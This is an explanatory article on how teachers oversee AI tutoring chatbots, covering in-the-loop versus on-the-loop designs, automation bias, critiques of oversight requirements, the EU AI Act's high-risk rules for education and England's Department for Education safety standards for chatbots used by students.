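# Teacher oversight of AI conversations in education: human-in-the-loop design and the requirements for trust

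## What it means for a teacher to be in the loop

An educational dialogue system is software that converses with students, in speech or writing, to help them learn. Nearly all current systems run on a large language model, an AI model trained on vast amounts of text to generate replies. The most familiar kind is the tutor, which works through problems with one student. A course assistant answers questions about a single course, such as when the exam is or how a step in last week's lecture works. Other systems join group discussions as a shared partner or a moderator.

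Suppose a fourteen-year-old solving 3x + 6 = 15 tells a chatbot tutor that x is 7. The tutor tells her to put 7 back into the equation. She gets 27 and writes that this is wrong but she doesn't know why. The tutor asks what she did with the 6, and she says she added it to the 15. It then asks, "What would undo a plus 6?" and she sees her mistake. The chatbot has withheld the answer, had her test her own result and traced a likely mistake. These are teaching decisions, but her teacher, who was helping someone else across the room, made none of them. *Will It Teach as Intended?* (2026), a paper on how teachers set up classroom chatbots, argues that teachers need the authority to configure, adjust or override what a chatbot does because they carry the final legal and professional responsibility for students' learning and safety.

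The idea of a tutoring machine is much older than the language model. In the OECD's *Personalisation of learning* (2021), Inge Molenaar, a Dutch researcher on learning technology, traces the field's dominant picture, one student alone with a smart computer and no teacher, to B. F. Skinner's teaching machines of the 1950s. The intelligent tutoring systems that followed continuously estimated what the student knew. AutoTutor, which Arthur Graesser and colleagues at the University of Memphis developed from the late 1990s, added conversation. It compared each typed answer with expected ideas and common misconceptions that people had written for the topic, then chose a hint, a prompt or a correction. In *Report from Workshop on Dialogue alongside Artificial Intelligence* (2025), McKenna, Rasmussen and colleagues write that Sten Ludvigsen of the University of Oslo dates a shift in the technology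 to around 2022. Before then, many educational systems relied on curated knowledge and fixed rules, while their successors predict text with no guarantee that it is true.

That break changed what oversight has to do. A patient teacher could have read AutoTutor's script for a topic before the lesson, but nobody can read in advance what a language model will write to a particular child. The model's defaults also work against tutoring. Chen, Molnar and colleagues point out in *Exploring Conversational Design Choices in LLMs for Pedagogical Purposes* (2025) that most language models produce direct answers.

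### Five points at which a person can act

Before the conversation, a teacher can configure the system by writing its system prompt (the text instruction that a language model receives ahead of the student's messages), choosing the material it draws on, and setting guardrails, which are rules or filters such as "do not give the answer". *ELEVATE* (2026), a design paper for a talking virtual tutor, lists four controls that a teacher should have, most of which are set at this stage: boundaries on content, policies for responses (hints first, for instance), and classroom norms such as a time limit on each session. It also recommends that teachers pick an explicit mode, such as exam preparation or special needs support, so that the software does not infer one without notice. Configuration takes little time, because an hour's work applies to every later conversation, but the teacher has to guess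 what students will type.

Under pre-approval, a person can review each message before the student sees it. The reviewer sends, changes or discards the AI's draft, as human tutors did in the trial reported in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025). This keeps any bad message the reviewer catches from reaching the student, but someone has to read every message the AI writes.

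During the conversation, a teacher can watch a dashboard that shows what students and the AI are doing, and can step in by pausing the chat, typing into it, or walking over to the student's desk. *ELEVATE*'s remaining control, override and escalation, also applies at this stage and includes handing sensitive cases to the teacher. Stepping in limits harm but cannot always prevent it, because the student has usually read the AI's message by then.

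After a conversation, the teacher can review transcripts or summaries, clear up a misunderstanding in the next lesson and change the settings. Someone also has the power to choose and buy the system, renew the contract or switch it off. *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), written for the European Commission by the High-Level Expert Group on AI, calls this power "human-in-command". In schools, a head teacher, district or ministry usually holds it, and a classroom teacher may have no say.

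Teachers also control the setting in which students use the software, and they can change it without altering the AI. Henrik Tjønn of the University of Oslo, whose work McKenna and colleagues summarise, observed Norwegian middle-school students using chatbots. Pairs who shared a chatbot discussed its replies and sometimes criticised them, while students working alone tended to accept them more passively. The conversations were much better when a teacher had first shown the class a few good questions to ask the chatbot.

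### In the loop, on the loop, and the levels of automation

In the strict sense, a human is in the loop when the AI's output takes effect only after a person has acted on it. A human is on the loop when the AI acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. A teacher who approves the AI's responses before students see them is in the loop, while one who follows conversations on a live dashboard is on the loop. A teacher who only configures the AI beforehand or reviews conversations afterward is neither, although researchers and vendors often describe all four arrangements as "human in the loop". This loose usage matters because it can make weak oversight seem as trustworthy as strong oversight.

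Which arrangement should a school want? In a 2020 report for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, Riina Vuorikari, Yves Punie and Marcelino Cabrera tied the choice to the harm that a wrong decision could do. Inria's *Teacher in the Loop* (2022), a training sheet from the French computing research institute, sets out their three approaches:

- **Teacher in the loop.** For software that marks high-stakes exams or diagnoses a learning disability, the system should only recommend. An educator reviews the recommendation, with enough information to judge it, and then decides whether to carry it out.
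- **Teacher over the loop.** For an adaptive platform that suggests the next learning activity, it is enough that the educator keeps an overview of the system's decisions.
- **Teacher out of the loop.** For an educational app that children use outside school, where harm is unlikely and would be slight, no educator needs to oversee it.

"Over the loop" is not defined consistently. Inria describes it as keeping an overview. INTEF's *Las tecnologías emergentes y la docencia* (2021), in which Spain's national institute for educational technology summarises the same report, describes it as being able to intervene when the system's behaviour needs changing. A teacher with a read-only dashboard would therefore be over the loop by Inria's description but not by INTEF's.

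The scheme also depends on sorting decisions by severity in advance, which is hard to do for a conversation. Giving a hint about an equation is among the lowest-stakes decisions in teaching, so keeping the teacher over the loop seems enough for a maths chatbot. But a student may type, between two exercises, that someone at home is hurting him, and the severity then jumps within a single message. A school that wants to apply the Joint Research Centre's logic to a chatbot therefore has to judge severity throughout the conversation, rather than once for the whole product, and needs a way to notice when it changes.

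Molenaar instead asks how much of the teacher's work the technology has taken over. She models her answer on the six levels the car industry uses to grade self-driving cars. She also distinguishes who controls the learning environment from who has to monitor it, two things that the word "oversight" covers.

| Level | Who controls | What the teacher monitors | Molenaar's example |
|---|---|---|---|
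| 0. Full teacher control | Teacher | Everything | Technology has no organising role |
| 1. Teacher assistance | Teacher | Everything | Dashboards, learning management systems |
| 2. Partial automation | Teacher, except for specific tasks | Everything, often through a dashboard | Snappet, which selects problems or gives feedback |
| 3. Conditional automation | Technology, for a broader set of tasks | How the technology is working; takes over when it sends an alert | Cognitive Tutor, which selects problems and comments on each step |
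| 4. High automation | Technology, within one subject area | Generally nothing | MathSpring, which also guides the choice of goals |
| 5. Full automation | Technology, across subjects and situations | Nothing | None yet; Alelo's language software may develop that way |

Molenaar thinks full automation may never suit education and doubts it is the right goal, since schools exist for more than tutoring in a subject. Her chapter predates the current chatbots, which don't fit the ladder well. A language-model tutor chooses every question, hint and example in the conversation, which looks like level 4. But level 3 already requires the technology to detect when it has stopped working well and alert the teacher. Systems like Cognitive Tutor can do some of this because they track expected progress and can flag a student who falls behind it. A language model may write a wrong explanation as fluently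 as a right one. A school can therefore end up with a tutor that runs the whole conversation, as at level 4, but doesn't alert the teacher when it stops working well.

*Towards Synergistic Teacher-AI Interactions with Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) later distinguished five levels of teacher-AI teaming, with the goal of synergy, in which the teacher and AI perform better together than either could alone. This goal is reasonable but separate from teacher control, because the pair could perform better while the teacher decides less.

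Researchers who study classroom talk have proposed a less graded approach. In September 2025, 19 of them, from 11 countries, met in Cambridge for the workshop at which Ludvigsen and Tjønn spoke. McKenna and colleagues report that the group's foremost design principle is to keep humans in the loop "at critical junctures" and not to let AI run high-stakes decisions or interactions without human oversight. For example, the AI might recommend something that a teacher or student then confirms or modifies, or it might facilitate a discussion that a teacher has set up and later debriefs. The participants also proposed a human check on any AI-generated content that goes to a whole class, easy ways to correct the AI, and dashboards that give an overview of every AI-student interaction. These tactics cover most of the five points of intervention, but they rest only on experienced opinion, and the participants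 did not test them against one another. Claude Sonnet 4, a language model, drafted the report from the participants' own texts, and people then revised it. The principle also leaves open which junctures are critical and what a human needs to be useful at them.

### When control is real

Meaningful control is oversight by someone who has the information, time, competence and authority to change what the AI does. If any of these is missing, a person is still formally in charge, but the AI behaves as it would without an overseer.

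Suppose the girl with the equation is one of 28 students in the room, all using the same faulty tutor. When a student writes "I don't get it" twice, the tutor stops giving hints and shows the full solution. The students copy it and move on. This is called cognitive offloading, where students use the system to avoid thinking they were meant to do themselves.

A teacher who lacks information never finds out that some students are receiving full solutions. Her dashboard counts completed problems, and those students complete the most, so they look like her best. Teachers can lose sight of who is struggling even when the software works as intended. *When Scaffolding Breaks* (2025) describes English-as-a-foreign-language classes where the teacher used to learn what the class found hard by hearing the same question repeatedly. This became less informative once students could ask a language model.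 The active students kept coming to the teacher, while others, who found the software less intimidating, asked the teacher less. The questions the teacher still heard therefore came disproportionately from the students who were least shy about asking.

If the teacher had the full transcripts, she would not have time to read them. If each of her 28 students gets one message a minute and she needs ten seconds to read each message, every minute of the lesson adds 280 seconds of reading. The Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) reports that Ben Green, a public policy scholar at the University of Michigan, made the same point about people who oversee spam-filter decisions at Google, who have many cases and a tight schedule.

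A dashboard might pick out six transcripts worth reading on a day when a history teacher is covering the class. He reads a clear, correct solution to an equation and concludes that the AI tutor is working properly. To see the fault, he would have to know that giving the solution at that moment took away the step the student needed to make, and that this behaviour comes from a setting rather than from how all such programs work.

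The regular teacher comes back and spots the problem at once, but the vendor controls the setting. She can write to a help desk, and meanwhile the school requires thirty minutes a week on the platform. She has everything she needs except the authority to change the setting. In each of these versions, the school could truthfully tell parents that a teacher oversees the tutor.

### Automation bias and calibrated trust

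A teacher who has all four can still fail to use them because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. This bias produces errors of commission, where a person follows a wrong output (a tutor approves a mistaken hint), and errors of omission, where a person misses a problem because the machine raised no alarm (the dashboard shows no red, so nobody looks). Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, on human oversight, mentions automation bias by name.

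The best classroom figures come from written feedback, which is closely related to conversation. *Understanding Teacher Revisions of Large Language Model-Generated Feedback* (Borchers, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1,349 feedback drafts that a language model wrote for 117 teachers on Tutoria, a platform for marking short answers. Teachers were in the loop because they could accept, edit or rewrite each draft before the student saw it. They accepted 77.8% of the drafts unchanged. About half of the teachers never edited a draft, while the tenth who edited most revised about two-thirds of theirs.

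For about four messages in five, the student read exactly what the model wrote, so the model's defaults and prompt determined how the student was taught. This does not prove that teachers approved drafts without scrutiny. Nobody recorded how many of the accepted drafts were bad, and a teacher who approves a good draft has done nothing wrong. Teachers reviewed only 11.5 drafts on average, with enormous variation, so some of those who "never edit" probably saw just a handful. They had also exercised some judgement before the model wrote each draft, because the platform had them mark the student's answer as correct, partially correct or incorrect.

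Teachers tended to edit the longer drafts, cutting them from about 48 words to 41 on average and often turning an explanation into a brief correction. A shorter reply may suit a tired student, but the cut may also remove the part that would have taught her something. Borchers and colleagues note that teachers hold mistaken beliefs about learning too, such as the myth of learning styles, so one cannot assume that a teacher's edit improves the draft.

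The standard account of appropriate trust in automation comes from engineering psychology. In *Trust in Automation*, Lee and See (2004) observe that people often have to rely on machines too complex for them to understand fully, and that trust then guides how much they rely on them. Misuse is relying on automation where it does not deserve it, and disuse is rejecting automation that would have helped, so more suspicion alone is not a cure. Trust is calibrated when it matches what the system can actually do. Lee and See add that good trust is also discriminating, meaning that it changes with real differences in capability and applies to particular functions and occasions. A teacher with calibrated trust might let the tutor run freely on linear equations, check it often on geometric proofs, and check everything again after the vendor changes the underlying model.

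Chen and colleagues applied the idea to chatbots about teaching. They interviewed five specialists who advise university instructors and ran design sessions with ten, who also rated ChatGPT's suggestions for 20 common teaching problems. The ratings averaged 7.05 out of 10 for relevance and 6.76 for reliability. This is about the range where it is hardest to judge how much to trust the suggestions, because they are too good to dismiss but not good enough to accept without checking. The specialists wanted systems that do not present their advice as authoritative, that prompt instructors to use their own expertise, and that point to sources an instructor can verify.

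The other popular remedy is to have the AI explain its output. At the Cambridge workshop, participants described an experiment in which some teachers got only scores from an AI grading assistant and others got scores with reasons. According to preliminary reports, the teachers who saw reasons trusted the system more, but they also spent more time discussing its reasoning and sometimes questioned it. Greater trust alone is not a success, because an explanation can raise trust in a bad grader as easily as in a good one. Discussing and questioning the reasoning is much closer to what calibration requires.

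### Green's case against relying on oversight

Green thinks the problem is more basic than design. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) surveys 41 policies that require people to oversee the algorithms governments use, and finds that they rest on the unexamined assumption that people can do this. Green argues that the evidence suggests they mostly cannot. They accept the algorithm's mistakes and override its correct decisions.

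His second step follows from the first. If oversight does not work, requiring it does harm, because the requirement makes a flawed system look safe enough to adopt. It also shifts blame to the teacher. Suppose a district buys a chatbot under a contract that says "teachers remain responsible for reviewing all AI output". When the chatbot gives a student harmful advice, the vendor cites the clause and the district blames the teacher, who had 28 conversations to review at once and was in the loop mainly as someone to hold responsible.

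Green would shift the burden to institutions. An agency that wants to use an algorithm would first have to justify using one and show evidence that its proposed oversight works. The public would then review the plan.

The best reply starts with a case that Green himself reports, in which staff who screened child welfare calls in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's mistaken risk scores. Interface design can also help. Chen and colleagues cite studies in which cognitive forcing, which makes people commit to their own judgement before they see the machine's, reduced overreliance. Green treats how far such improvements can go as an open empirical question. A defender of classroom oversight can add that a teacher is better placed than most of the officials in his survey, who may see a file only once. The teacher knows the student, sees her again the next day, and can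 discover from her next piece of work that the tutor misled her.

This reply seems right within its limits, but it involves a large concession. It supports only oversight that someone has shown to work for a given task and number of students, so it doesn't help the district with the clause. It also doesn't address the objection about blame, since a teacher who catches most errors can still be blamed for the one she missed.

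### What "trustworthy" has to cover

Teacher oversight meets only part of what a trustworthy AI system requires. The High-Level Expert Group on AI named seven requirements for AI in general: human agency and oversight, technical robustness and safety, privacy and data governance, transparency, diversity and fairness, societal and environmental well-being, and accountability. None of the seven concerns teaching. The European Commission gives educators separate advice in its *Guidelines on the ethical use of artificial intelligence and data*, which it revised in 2026 to explain how teachers can use AI in line with the AI Act and EU data protection law.

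Broadly, a system that talks with students should give them accurate information and teach soundly, which includes not giving a correct answer at the wrong moment. It should keep children safe, both by protecting them from harmful content and by responding appropriately when a child discloses something serious. It should protect students' privacy, treat different groups fairly, and be transparent, so that students know they are talking to a machine and teachers can find out why it gave a particular hint. An identifiable person or body should be accountable when something goes wrong.

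A teacher with meaningful control can do a lot about failures of accuracy, teaching and safety, because they show up inside single conversations. But a teacher can't learn from a transcript how long a vendor keeps the recordings, and may miss unfairness even after reading everything. *Guiding questions for educators regarding Human Agency and Oversight of AI*, a checklist for schools, includes the question of whether the teacher can notice anomalies or possible discrimination. Often the teacher won't be able to. Borchers and colleagues cite controlled experiments in which language models' feedback on essays varied with gendered wording, a bias that can be hard to detect. If a tutor gives slightly thinner explanations to students who write in a second language, each explanation may look acceptable by itself, and the pattern appears only when someone compares hundreds of them. That comparison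 is work for a vendor, a district or a regulator, because it requires data that no single classroom holds.

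## European Union: when the law requires human oversight of a teaching chatbot

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, entered into force in August 2024. It bans a few uses of AI and imposes strict duties on "high-risk" systems and lighter duties on many others. Human oversight is one of the strict duties, so the Act requires a school to have someone oversee a chatbot only if the chatbot is high-risk. Under the interpretation in the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), an ordinary tutoring chatbot is not high-risk.

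The Act divides responsibility between the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. The deployer of a classroom chatbot is usually the school or the authority that runs the school.

### How the Act sorts education systems

Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses. Point 3 covers education and contains four:

- (a) deciding on admission, or assigning people to institutions or programmes;
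- (b) evaluating learning outcomes, including when those outcomes steer the learning process;
- (c) assessing what level of education a person will receive or be able to access;
- (d) monitoring students for prohibited behaviour during tests.

A chatbot could fall under any of these. The European Commission's *Education and vocational training*, a web page of examples, places software that recommends a beginner or an advanced class for a new student under (c). A university chatbot that answers questions about entry requirements does not fall under (a), because it does not influence who is admitted. Item (b) is the difficult one to apply to a tutoring chatbot.

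In its draft, the European Commission interprets (b) more narrowly than the literal wording, which covers almost any tutor. A program that marks an answer wrong and then picks an easier problem has evaluated an outcome and used it to steer learning. Under the draft, (b) covers only systems that feed a summative evaluation, which leads to a grade or qualification, or closes a formal unit such as a term. This includes systems that set intermediate grades which later count towards the final one. Formative evaluation, which takes place while the student is learning and aims to improve her performance, is not covered. This excludes tutoring systems that give personalised feedback, adaptive systems that adjust difficulty, and analytics platforms that show teachers how students are progressing.

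This reading is sensible but open to challenge. In education, the Act is meant to regulate systems that can shape the course of a person's life. One bad hint won't do that, and it would be odd to regulate every quiz app like an admissions algorithm. But a tutor that gives a weaker student easier work for a whole year can affect her final exam without ever grading her, and the Act itself refers to steering the learning process. The European Commission's documents are also inconsistent. Its revised ethical guidelines for educators, issued earlier in 2026, count tools for tracking student progress as high-risk, while its draft classification guidelines leave such platforms out of that category. Neither document is binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle the question.

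### The filter, and why a teacher's sign-off doesn't open it

If a system falls under one of the listed uses but plays only a minor part in it, the provider can judge for itself that the system is exempt. Article 6(3), which the European Commission calls the filter, allows this in four cases: the system performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of a completed human activity, detects patterns in past human decisions, or does preparatory work for an assessment. The Commission gives as examples a program that calculates a student's weighted average grade and one that checks a teacher's exam for ambiguous wording.

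The filter does not apply to a system that profiles people, meaning it automatically processes personal data to evaluate things such as a person's performance or behaviour. The Commission expects that the educational AI systems on the list will often do this.

Under the Commission's draft, adding a teacher's approval does not take a product out of the high-risk class, because classification depends on the system's purpose, which a person's involvement does not change. Human involvement can help to show that a task is procedural or preparatory, but requiring it is not enough for an exemption. This answers part of Green's objection to oversight requirements, since a vendor cannot avoid the high-risk class by adding a nominal overseer.

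One published example is hard to reconcile with this. The European Commission would exempt software that confirms or rejects an exam supervisor's suspicion that a student is cheating, on the ground that it improves a completed human activity. A suspicion is hardly a completed assessment, and a supervisor who already suspects a student is badly placed to question software that confirms the suspicion. The software also judges a student's behaviour by analysing her keystrokes and mouse movements, which looks a lot like profiling.

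### Two examples worked through

The European Commission's draft guidelines describe a "personalised learning assistant" that gives students feedback as they work. At the end of each unit, it generates a report with grades, areas of strength and weakness, and recommendations. Most of this is formative, but the teacher also uses the reports when deciding grades at the end of the academic period. The assistant therefore influences a summative evaluation and comes under point 3(b).

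The assistant is high-risk because its provider cannot use the filter. A report that grades a student contains an assessment, so it is more than preparation for one. The assistant also works out a student's strengths and weaknesses from her data, which is almost certainly profiling, and profiling by itself rules out the filter.

The draft's other example is a learning companion for students with autism, dyslexia or ADHD. It might read text aloud to a dyslexic student, enlarge the type, suggest a break and adjust the pace as she works. It probably profiles students at least as closely as the assistant does, and the teacher also uses its output to plan her teaching. But its provider does not intend it to determine grades or assess learning, so point 3(b) does not cover it. Profiling does not change this, because it only removes an exemption that the companion doesn't need.

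Both systems adapt to the student and inform the teacher, but the law classifies them differently because the teacher's grades depend on only one of them.

### When a teacher starts to grade the chats

A school can cross that line long after it buys the software, even if the software hasn't changed. For example, it might buy a chatbot tutor for practice in the autumn, and in the spring a maths teacher might decide that students' conversations with it will count for a tenth of the term grade.

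Some educators already recommend grading conversations with AI. One is Mike Kentz, who has taught in schools and at college and runs AI Friction Labs. EdSurge's *A New Classroom Use for Artificial Intelligence*, a podcast summary from November 2026, describes his approach. He starts from a study in which most middle-school students with access to an AI maths tutor rarely used it. Working with a tutor that asks questions takes more effort than closing the tab or getting the answer from another chatbot, and Kentz thinks that making the tutor compulsory won't help students who have never learned what good engagement looks like. So he grades the chat itself, capping it at around ten messages to keep the marking manageable. He and the students work out the criteria by comparing a strong chat with a poor one, and the students reflect before and after. In one exercise, they explain tangent lines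 to an AI that plays a confused classmate.

As Kentz describes it, the teacher does the evaluating, so a European school that copied him would have a good argument that its chatbot still doesn't evaluate learning outcomes, although the draft guidelines don't discuss such a case. The argument weakens once the AI's judgement influences the grade. If 28 students each have a ten-message chat, reading alone takes the teacher about 47 minutes at ten seconds per message. If she instead asks the chatbot to summarise the chats and rate the reasoning in them, and then grades from the summaries, she is doing what the teacher in the Commission's learning-assistant example does.

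Who is responsible for the change depends on the purpose for which the provider sold the system. The European Commission determines that purpose from the provider's instructions, sales material and technical documentation. If a company advertises its reports as a help with grading, its system is high-risk from the start, even if its terms of service exclude grading.

If the company really sold a practice tool, the school gave it the new purpose. Under Article 25, a deployer that modifies a system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk can take on the provider's obligations. These include assessing and reducing risks, documenting the system in detail and ensuring its accuracy and security. Hardly any school could do this for another company's language model. It is unclear whether one teacher's marking scheme is enough to modify the purpose, and the Commission is preparing separate guidelines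 on Article 25. Before buying a tutoring chatbot, a cautious school would decide whether any of its output may count towards grades and get the vendor's position in writing.

### What Article 14 would mean in a class of 28

Article 14, in the European Commission's consolidated text of July 2026, places its duties on the provider, which must supply a high-risk system in a way that enables the people overseeing it to do five things, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. As an example, suppose the faulty tutor from earlier, which shows the full solution when a student writes "I don't get it" twice, also writes a report on each of the 28 students with a suggested grade.

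The teacher must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, and to monitor it well enough to notice when something is wrong. Here she would need to know that the suggested grade rises with every completed problem, including those the tutor solved. The provider can explain that in the documentation, but she would have to do her own checking to notice the fault. For example, she could give a ten-minute paper quiz once a unit and compare the results with the reports.

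She also has to be able to remain aware of automation bias. This is the weakest of the five requirements, because a warning on the screen might satisfy it, and a tired teacher can know about the bias and still accept a plausible grade. Writing down her own grade before opening the report would be more effective. If she did this for all 28 students, the tutor would save her no marking time, but doing it for five or six picked at random would be manageable and would show her how far the tutor's grades differ from hers.

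The teacher also has to be able to interpret the output correctly. A report that gives a student 80% for linear equations could mean that the student solved four problems out of five, has an estimated 80% chance of solving the next one, or is four-fifths of the way through the unit. Each would justify a different grade. The teacher can't tell which is meant from the number alone, so she depends on the provider's explanation.

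The fourth ability is to decide against using the system in a particular situation, or to disregard, override or reverse its output. A teacher can change a grade in seconds, but she can't take back a message that a student has already read. Article 14 therefore suits an AI tutor's reports much better than its conversations with students.

Last, she has to be able to intervene in the system's operation or halt it, through a stop button or something similar that leaves it in a safe state. In a classroom, the control would have to be on her own screen, since a vendor's help desk is too slow. Ideally it would stop one conversation without stopping the other 27, and save the student's work. She also needs another activity for the class in case she stops them all.

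Providers may identify measures for the deployer to carry out instead of building all this into the software. A company could therefore meet part of the requirement by instructing schools to have a teacher check every report before it counts. The measures must be commensurate with the risks and the context of use, so a school could object to an instruction that a teacher with 28 students couldn't follow. If no one objects, the instruction works much like a contract clause that makes teachers responsible for reviewing all AI output.

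### Whom the school must assign

Article 26 requires the school to assign human oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". This covers most of what makes control meaningful, since it names competence and authority and Article 14 covers information, but it leaves out time. A teacher who wants a free period to check reports would have to argue that it counts as "necessary support", and the same article leaves the school free to organise its own resources.

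The requirement of authority would still rule out some convenient arrangements. A teaching assistant who can read the reports but not change a grade doesn't have it. A classroom teacher can change grades but perhaps not the tutor's settings, so a school might need to assign a second person who can change them or suspend the system. The school would also need to do more than write down their names. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article from a professional association for privacy specialists, describes a common failing in which organisations point to an organisational chart and assume it is enough.

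Article 26 also requires the school to follow the provider's instructions and monitor how the system operates. If the school has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. It must keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months, which for an AI tutor could mean storing records of children's conversations. It must also tell students when a high-risk system helps to make decisions about them. Under Article 86, a student significantly harmed by such a decision can ask for an explanation of the AI's role in it. The European Commission notes that schools will have to assess the effect of a high-risk tool on fundamental rights.

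### Duties that reach every chatbot

Even when a tutor is outside the high-risk class, Article 50 of the Act requires its provider to inform people that they are interacting with an AI system. This is trivial for a product labelled as a chatbot, but it matters more when the tutor has a human name and voice, or when a teacher and an AI both write in the same chat window.

Article 4 covers AI literacy, the skills and knowledge to use AI in an informed way. Schools originally had to ensure, as best they could, that staff who work with AI had enough of these skills and knowledge. *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, a guide from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, reports that amendments in 2026 softened this requirement. Providers and deployers must now take measures to help develop AI literacy, but need not guarantee any individual's level. A school that runs a training session on its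 new AI tutor probably complies, even if teachers still can't recognise when the tutor gives a solution at the wrong time.

The Act also bans AI systems that infer emotions in schools and workplaces, except for medical or safety reasons. This affects the design of tutors, because a tutor that could tell when a student was bored or frustrated might teach better. The European Commission lists inferring students' interest and attention among the prohibited uses. Here too, a school's decision can change the legal position. The ban does not cover a language app with emotion recognition when someone uses it independently of any school, but it applies once a school requires students to use the app.

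The ban does not cover emotion inferred from the content of typed text, at least on the Commission's interpretation. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* and the law firm CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices Part II* both report this from the Commission's 2025 guidelines on prohibited practices. The guidelines limit the ban to emotion inferred from biometric data, which comes from a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, such as her face or voice. Keystroke patterns also count as biometric data, as the law firm Freshfields points out, so the ban covers emotion inferred from the way a student types. An AI tutor may therefore treat "this is stupid, I give up" as a sign of frustration, but may not infer frustration from hesitant typing or a tense voice.

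Limiting the ban to biometric data is the European Commission's interpretation, and a court could disagree. The ban, as quoted in the Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, covers systems that "infer emotions of a natural person" and does not mention biometric data. The Commission takes the limit from the Act's separate definition of an emotion recognition system. While that interpretation stands, a chatbot can detect distress in a typed message without relying on the safety exception, which the Future of Privacy Forum describes as narrow and not covering general monitoring of well-being.

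### When the duties start

The rules on disclosure, literacy and emotion recognition already apply, but those for high-risk systems in Annex III, including Articles 14 and 26, do not apply until 2 December 2027. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but nine days before that date the EU published the AI Omnibus, a package of amendments that postponed them. The Future of Privacy Forum attributes the delay to late technical standards and a need for more guidance, and finds that the Omnibus left the Act's core obligations unchanged. The European Commission says that, under a transitional rule, some older systems come under the Act only when their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

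The classification guidelines still appear to be a draft in early December 2026. The European Commission published them on 19 May 2026 and took comments until 23 July. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a blog post from a compliance software company, reports that the Commission plans to adopt the final version by the end of the year. The Omnibus gives it until the beginning of August 2027. The final version could therefore still reverse the classifications of the learning assistant and the companion, but a school buying a tutor now has no better guide than the draft.

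### What the Commission asks of teachers in the meantime

Until December 2027, most of what the EU asks of a teacher who oversees a chatbot is voluntary. The European Commission's revised ethical guidelines consist largely of questions for teachers and schools to ask themselves, their vendors or their education ministry. On oversight, a teacher should ask whether she knows what to check in the AI's output, whether she could detect a mistake, and whether she can adjust the output before a student uses it and intervene afterwards. The school should ask who is responsible for validating the output and whether teachers can override the AI. Answering "no" need not rule a tool out, but the school should then take a further step, such as questioning the provider or adding a safeguard.

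The questions are good, but acting on them can conflict with the reason for using the tool. In one of the guidelines' scenarios, English teachers try a language model that comments on students' essays within minutes. The Commission first suggests asking whether the teacher can review and adjust the comments before a student uses them. The guidelines leave the teacher to decide whether to do so, but if she does, students will have to wait until she has time to read 28 sets of comments, and they will lose much of the benefit of fast feedback.

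The Commission recommends that schools introduce AI gradually, because a school may find it impossible to withdraw a system that has become part of its routines. It advises schools to try a tool with one group of students first, decide beforehand what would count as success, and agree with the provider on how it will handle reported problems.

Other questions go beyond Article 14. Does the teacher encourage students to think about why the AI made a particular suggestion? Can a student who is uncomfortable with a suggestion discuss it? Has the tool made anyone anxious, bored or dependent on it? A teacher who knows her class can largely answer these questions without reading transcripts.

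## England: safety standards for chatbots used by students

England has no equivalent of the EU's AI Act, but its Department for Education has written safety standards that cover ordinary tutoring chatbots, which EU law largely does not regulate. The first edition, *Generative AI* (2025), appeared on 22 January 2025 and described outcomes without prescribing how companies should reach them. The current edition, *Generative AI* (2026), dated 19 January 2026, adds four areas (cognitive development, emotional and social development, mental health, and manipulation) and is far more specific, even listing phrases that chatbots should avoid.

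Education secretary Bridget Phillipson announced the additions. In the Department for Education's *Education Secretary speech at Global AI Safety Summit*, she referred to high-profile cases that had raised the possibility of a link between unregulated conversational AI and self-harm.

The standards are guidance for companies that supply schools and colleges. A school can use them to decide what to buy, but a company does not break the law merely by falling short of them. Tim Davies, who took part in a project that asked students what they wanted from AI in education, thinks their views shaped many of the additions to the standards. In *Student Voice and the EdTech Product Safety Expectations*, Davies (2026) suspects that many tools already in schools won't yet meet the standards.

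### What the department expects

| Area | What the product should do | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Content filtering | Block harmful content for the whole conversation, across languages and despite misspellings | Respond to alerts |
| Logging and alerts | Record prompts and replies; report attempts to reach harmful content, and possible safeguarding disclosures | Supervisors and the safeguarding lead receive alerts |
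| Privacy | Explain its use of data in language a child can follow; make no commercial use of personal data without a lawful basis | School and supplier share the legal duties |
| Testing | Work as intended for a realistic range of users, with new tests for each new version or model | Suppliers test with children and others |
| Cognitive development | Give hints before solutions; track cognitive offloading | Teachers read reports and may approve a change of mode |
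| Emotional and social development | Avoid a human persona; limit time; watch for signs of dependence | Teachers reset or override time limits; the safeguarding lead hears of worrying patterns |
| Mental health | Detect distress and direct the student to human help | The safeguarding lead receives flags |
| Manipulation | Avoid flattery, pressure, deception and unjustified confidence | No specific role |

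Further standards deal with security, intellectual property and governance, which includes a formal way to complain.

The most demanding standards for a tutor concern cognitive development. By default, a product should not give final answers, full solutions or complete worked examples. It should start with a hint or a partial step, ask the student for input, and show the full solution only after "a genuine learner attempt". The faulty tutor from earlier, which gives the solution to anyone who writes "I don't get it" twice, would fail this standard.

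The product should also report to teachers how often students ask it to do their thinking and how often it complies. The faulty tutor's dashboard lacked this information. A count of the solutions the tutor gave students would have exposed the fault within a lesson.

The Department for Education gives examples such as clicking a button to reveal a solution or pasting text into an answer box, which software can log easily. Counting is harder in a conversation, where a student can get a whole solution by asking for one more hint six times, or type a random number to make it look as if she has tried. The standards do not define a genuine attempt, so each company has to decide what counts as one. The department is now working with Oxford's education department on practical illustrations, and the University of Oxford's *Call for Submissions* asks for imagined products and interactions that would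 help people understand the standards in practice.

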